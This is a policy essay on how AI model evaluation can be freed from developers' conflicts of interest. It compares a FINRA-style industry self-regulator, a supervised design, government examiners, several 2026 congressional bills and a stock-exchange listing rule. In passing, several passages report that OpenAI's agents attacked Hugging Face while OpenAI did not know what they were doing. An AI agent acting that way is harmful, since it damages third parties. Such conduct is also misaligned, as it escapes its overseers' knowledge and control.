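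Insurers could also pay for evaluations. Brundage and colleagues argue that an insurer wants an accurate assessment because it loses money if it underestimates a danger. But its losses are capped at the policy limit, so it would have less reason to pay for tests of disasters much larger than that. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

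A pooled fund would do little to make METR more independent of Anthropic, because Anthropic already doesn't pay METR for its work. A right to continue that work after a critical report would help METR more, and a developer could grant this right by contract or a legislature by law. A fund also would not stop a developer from redacting evidence or limiting what evaluators may examine.

An honest report must also reach someone with the power to act on it. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity, and the researchers linked its inspections of the plants they studied to 4,269 warnings and penalties over four years. Anthropic was free to disagree when METR concluded that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold for AI research.

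## Would an industry self-regulator or government examiners remove the conflict?

No evaluator of AI models reports to anyone with as much authority over US developers as Gujarat's regulator has over the state's factories. Several 2026 proposals would create that authority. Some would give it to a private body modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) for US brokerage firms, and others would put government examiners inside the companies.

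### How the plan lost its supervisor

In April 2026, Thomas proposed that the federal government regulate AI through a self-regulatory organization (SRO) supervised by a government agency. Developers soon had a practical reason to like the idea, because the government had begun to intervene without clear rules. In June, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 model, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought these steps were excessive for the safety problems officials had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

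Google published a plan that month for a FINRA-style body, which it called a "FARO". OpenAI preferred to build on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. OpenAI's blueprint would also have written the main state AI laws into federal law and then overridden the states, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal for an industry self-regulator on July 14. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, explains that leading developers would fund the body, and that its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become compulsory for any frontier model distributed in the United States.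 On July 17, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for a regulator that would report to the SEC.

The federal version then stalled. A draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In a Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 blames public opposition from the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. 李 adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

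OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to set it up without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

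The companies do not appear to have launched it by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Developers may therefore have to choose auditors before the body meant to certify those auditors exists.

### What FINRA has that a voluntary body lacks

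Most brokerage firms need FINRA membership to stay in business, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can't simply resign. The SEC has to approve those rules, and they bind members with the force of law. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The Standards Authority would lack all of this unless a government provided it. Its founders have not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules, and a member could presumably leave. Meta and many developers of open models would reportedly be outside the first round of assessments. The voluntary association of US securities dealers had the same problem in the 1930s.

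A voluntary standard could still gain some legal force through SB 53. If a developer wrote the Authority's standard into its safety framework, California could fine the developer for breaching it, but the developer could later remove the standard.

Competition law may also hinder industry self-regulation. If three developers agreed to hold back a type of model until it passed a common test, a customer or a smaller competitor could complain that they had agreed to restrict supply. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. In the meantime, he suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would give its members a similar exemption.

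Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now runs a safety research nonprofit, understood the practical case for starting Hassabis's plan with volunteers, but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules and independent audits of whether companies met them. Without a date or a trigger for the change, companies that benefit from a voluntary system could argue indefinitely that the tests were not ready.

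The reported shortlist for the Authority's leadership shows how hard it will be to find experts without ties. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI director. Barnes would be advising a body that certifies organizations like her own, and Christiano would be advising on standards for a company he helps govern. Both are well qualified. Some people on the list had not yet been approached, so it is possible that neither will be appointed.

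### Thomas's design

Thomas has set out the most detailed plan for a supervised body. Every developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations would have to obey the body's rules, although foreign companies would have no vote. A supervising agency would set and update this threshold, because existing members would be tempted to choose one that suited them. He would form the agency from the parts of CAISI that test models and coordinate between agencies. The SEC knows how to oversee self-regulatory organizations, but it has neither the technical expertise nor the security clearances to judge tests for biological or cyber weapons.

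Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together, so no company would be guaranteed a seat. Only the board could remove its members. Thomas considers this important because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, which leaves any supervising agency open to political pressure.

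The rule for choosing independent governors is more questionable. A candidate would need a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. FINRA's board has 10 industry and 12 public governors. On a board of that size, a candidate would need six industry votes, so any five industry governors could block someone they thought too strict. If they kept blocking candidates until three independent seats were empty, industry would have a majority of 10 to 9. The supervisor could veto candidates but couldn't appoint them. Thomas wants both sides' approval so that industry will respect the independent governors, which is a real benefit. Letting the supervisor fill any seat still empty after a deadline would keep most of that benefit and remove the reason to stall.

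The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This is better than direct contributions from developers, because if five developers each paid a fifth of the budget, expelling one would cost the body 20% of its income. The National Stock Exchange had the same kind of problem with its largest member. Under the levy, expelling a developer would not directly reduce the body's income if other customers bought the computing power that developer had been buying. The law would set upper and lower limits on the levy, and the supervisor would approve the budget.

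The body would have separate staff for examining developers and designing tests. The examiners would review every stage of a model, from its training data to monitoring after release, and models that developers use only internally would also have to pass. If a developer contested a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. A formal decision could go to the board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court. The body would handle inspections and lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, and would mostly leave large fines and suspensions to the supervisor.

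To keep the body from writing one weak set of rules and stopping, the supervisor could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the threat of such intervention makes the private body strict. That threat depends on the supervisor being able to write a good rule itself, and CAISI is not obviously ready to do that. Its director resigned in July after about three months in the job, and the administration had already replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic.

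### How strict has FINRA been?

FINRA, the model for these plans, has a mixed record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring the firms that pay its bills over the investors it should protect. Kahn also cites Brad Bennett, a former head of FINRA's enforcement department, who said that its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to comply. If compliance cost a firm $10 million a year and breaking the rules brought a $6 million fine every three years, the fines would average $2 million a year, and the firm would save $8 million a year by not complying.

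FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label high-risk firms "restricted", which is meant for repeat offenders. It labeled none in the first year it had this power. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, based on customer complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to expelled firms. SLCG isn't a neutral observer, because it works with law firms in securities disputes, and new procedures often start slowly. Still, a strict reading of the criteria is unlikely to be the only reason FINRA labeled none of these firms.

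In the best-known study of misconduct by individuals, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records for 2005 to 2015. They found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit further misconduct. Around half lost their jobs after an offense, but many of those who did found work at another firm in the industry, so FINRA evidently lets many known offenders continue.

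This doesn't show that a government agency would have done better, and the SEC missed or tolerated plenty of misconduct at the exchanges. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. A similar public record for AI developers would be an improvement even if the body that kept it was lenient.

Expulsion would be a much weaker threat in AI than in the securities industry. FINRA supervises thousands of firms and can expel one without disturbing the market. An AI self-regulator would have only a handful of large members, and expelling some of them would cut off millions of customers. It would probably rely on delays and extra conditions instead, so the size of those smaller penalties would matter more.

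### Is a lawful private regulator still a fast one?

US courts allow private bodies to help regulate an industry only if a public agency keeps ultimate authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court in Washington found in 2024 that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and concerned expulsion, so it doesn't bar FINRA from regulating in general. But a self-regulator's decision to keep an AI model off the market could be as serious for a developer as expulsion is for a brokerage firm, and it would probably need similar review.

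In a 2026 paper, Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, grants that the government lacks expertise and moves too slowly, and calls this a "serious argument" for giving private experts substantial authority (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). But he considers the argument incomplete, because earlier experiments with self-regulation failed in recurring ways and ran into constitutional barriers.

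An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that a self-regulatory organization is meant to move faster than an agency, but the approvals, appeals and reviews it needs to be lawful bring back the delay. The essay cites the history of securities regulation, where the SEC started as a backstop and took over more and more of the decisions, especially after 1975.

The objection is strong for only some decisions. Suppose the private body tests each model for 30 days, and an agency has up to 60 more to review any refusal. A developer would wait 30 days if its model passed and up to 90 if it failed. The body could also update its test methods without approval, as long as the binding rules stayed the same. Agency review would therefore mostly delay refusals, where a second look is most justified.

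Besides being faster, an SRO could pay its staff more than a government agency could. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency everything an SRO has, but notes that Congress doesn't write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million a year, which a supervised private body could pay. This may be the best argument for the SRO, since every developer and evaluator wants to hire the same few hundred people.

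Cato would instead split the work among several private bodies, each attached to an agency that knows the subject. One for cyberattacks could answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological dangers to the health department. They would test and advise, while the government would still decide whether to punish a developer or block a model. CAISI would define which models are covered and set a minimum standard, partly to stop developers from steering their models to the most lenient body. The plan suits weapons better than loss of control. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim faced a cyberattack, but OpenAI didn't know what its own agents were doing, and no existing agency specializes in that problem.

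### Would the largest companies run it?

A body that decides which models count as "frontier" and how developers must test them can raise costs for its members and for companies that take no part in its decisions. A large developer can absorb a 30-day delay and pay compliance staff more easily than a startup can. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that the Standards Authority would keep competitors out, particularly developers of open models, who might have little say in the standards.

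Thomas replies that developers' rivalry would make the body stricter, because each rule burdens some companies more than others and so at least one member will always want it enforced. That seems right for a single dispute, but the same few companies would deal with one another repeatedly, and one that demands a harsh penalty for a competitor this year may face one itself next year. They could easily settle into leaving one another alone, as Nasdaq's dealers did. Some also have financial ties. Google has invested in Anthropic, so two of the Authority's three founders share an interest in at least some decisions.

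In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, former officials and policy experts Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies that borrowers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. They are only partly reassured by FINRA's majority of public governors, because those governors can develop their own interests and drift from the public's priorities.

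Their remedy is to separate setting standards from running tests. Only funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers could fund shared testing equipment. The standards work would be fairly cheap, since it takes far fewer people and computers than running tests. Part of the conflict would remain if developers could still decide what evaluators see for each release. The same experts also warn that a body with early access to every company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a danger FINRA never faced.

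Developers can also influence a regulator before it exists, and a company that sincerely wants regulation can still prefer a version that suits its business. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. OpenAI, by contrast, asked Congress in September for mandatory rules with independent assessment and tests before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

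### Examiners from the government

Many advocacy groups want the government to write the rules itself. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding standards set by government, "not AI companies", with mandatory independent audits. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups called the developers' voluntary steps progress but said they go only as far as the companies allow.

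Three bills in Congress would move in this direction. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
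| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Developers need approval before release | No |
| How the government can stop a model | Commerce Secretary can block its release | It can refuse approval | It can block a dangerous model |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to remove the developer's conflict of interest. Evaluators would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release, so they would review even an unreleased research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The developer could not replace an evaluator it disliked, whereas Anthropic presumably could replace METR. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so the company that can prevent such harm would bear more of its cost.

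Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of three sponsors of an outline for AI safety legislation, said that "no industry gets to police itself", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal, would similarly place federal examiners at the most advanced developers, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear plants. It would also sort models into published hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, so that a developer could no longer quietly change what counts as too dangerous.

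Government examiners would have conflicts of their own. The government buys AI. According to the proposal for hazard levels, the Pentagon spent almost $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. The government also wants American companies to stay ahead of China's. An examiner might therefore feel pressure to approve a model that the armed forces were waiting for. An administration that dislikes a company could also press examiners to reject its models. And examiners who hope for a job at a developer, at several times their government salary, have a reason to avoid making enemies there.

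MONITOR and FRONTIER would need fewer government experts, but their results would depend on who picks and pays the verification organizations. If each developer chose its own verifier, the arrangement would resemble Gujarat's before the lottery, except that the government could still block a model on other evidence.

| Option | Conflict it would reduce | Conflict it would leave or create |
|---|---|---|
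| Standards Authority without government oversight | A developer writes its own tests and can loosen them alone | The largest developers write the tests together and may burden competitors |
| Supervised SRO on Thomas's design | A developer judges whether its own model may go on sale | Members may go easy on one another, or block strict governors |
| Government evaluators (SAFE AI Act) | A developer chooses who examines it | The government is also a customer and a promoter of the industry |
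| Verification organizations (MONITOR, FRONTIER) | A developer has the only word on its test results | Verifiers may need developers' goodwill to get more work |

None of the three bills is law. The draft SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of it would not take effect until 18 months after passage, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

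### A listing rule for AI safety

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small US exchange, has proposed a narrower approach that needs no new law. Its rules would require an independent examination every year and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The exchange is already a self-regulatory organization (SRO), so if the SEC approves the rules, they will bind the companies they cover for as long as those companies are listed there.

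This rule would replace a developer's private assurance with an outside examination, but it would bring back an old conflict at exchanges: the exchange earns fees from the companies it would have to discipline, and they can list elsewhere. Even the far larger New York Stock Exchange gave way over dual-class shares when faced with the threat of companies leaving. Delisting a developer over a safety failure would also hurt its shareholders without taking the model off the market. The rule would probably work best as a public commitment. A developer that listed there voluntarily would invite scrutiny it could have avoided, and investors would notice if it left after a bad report.
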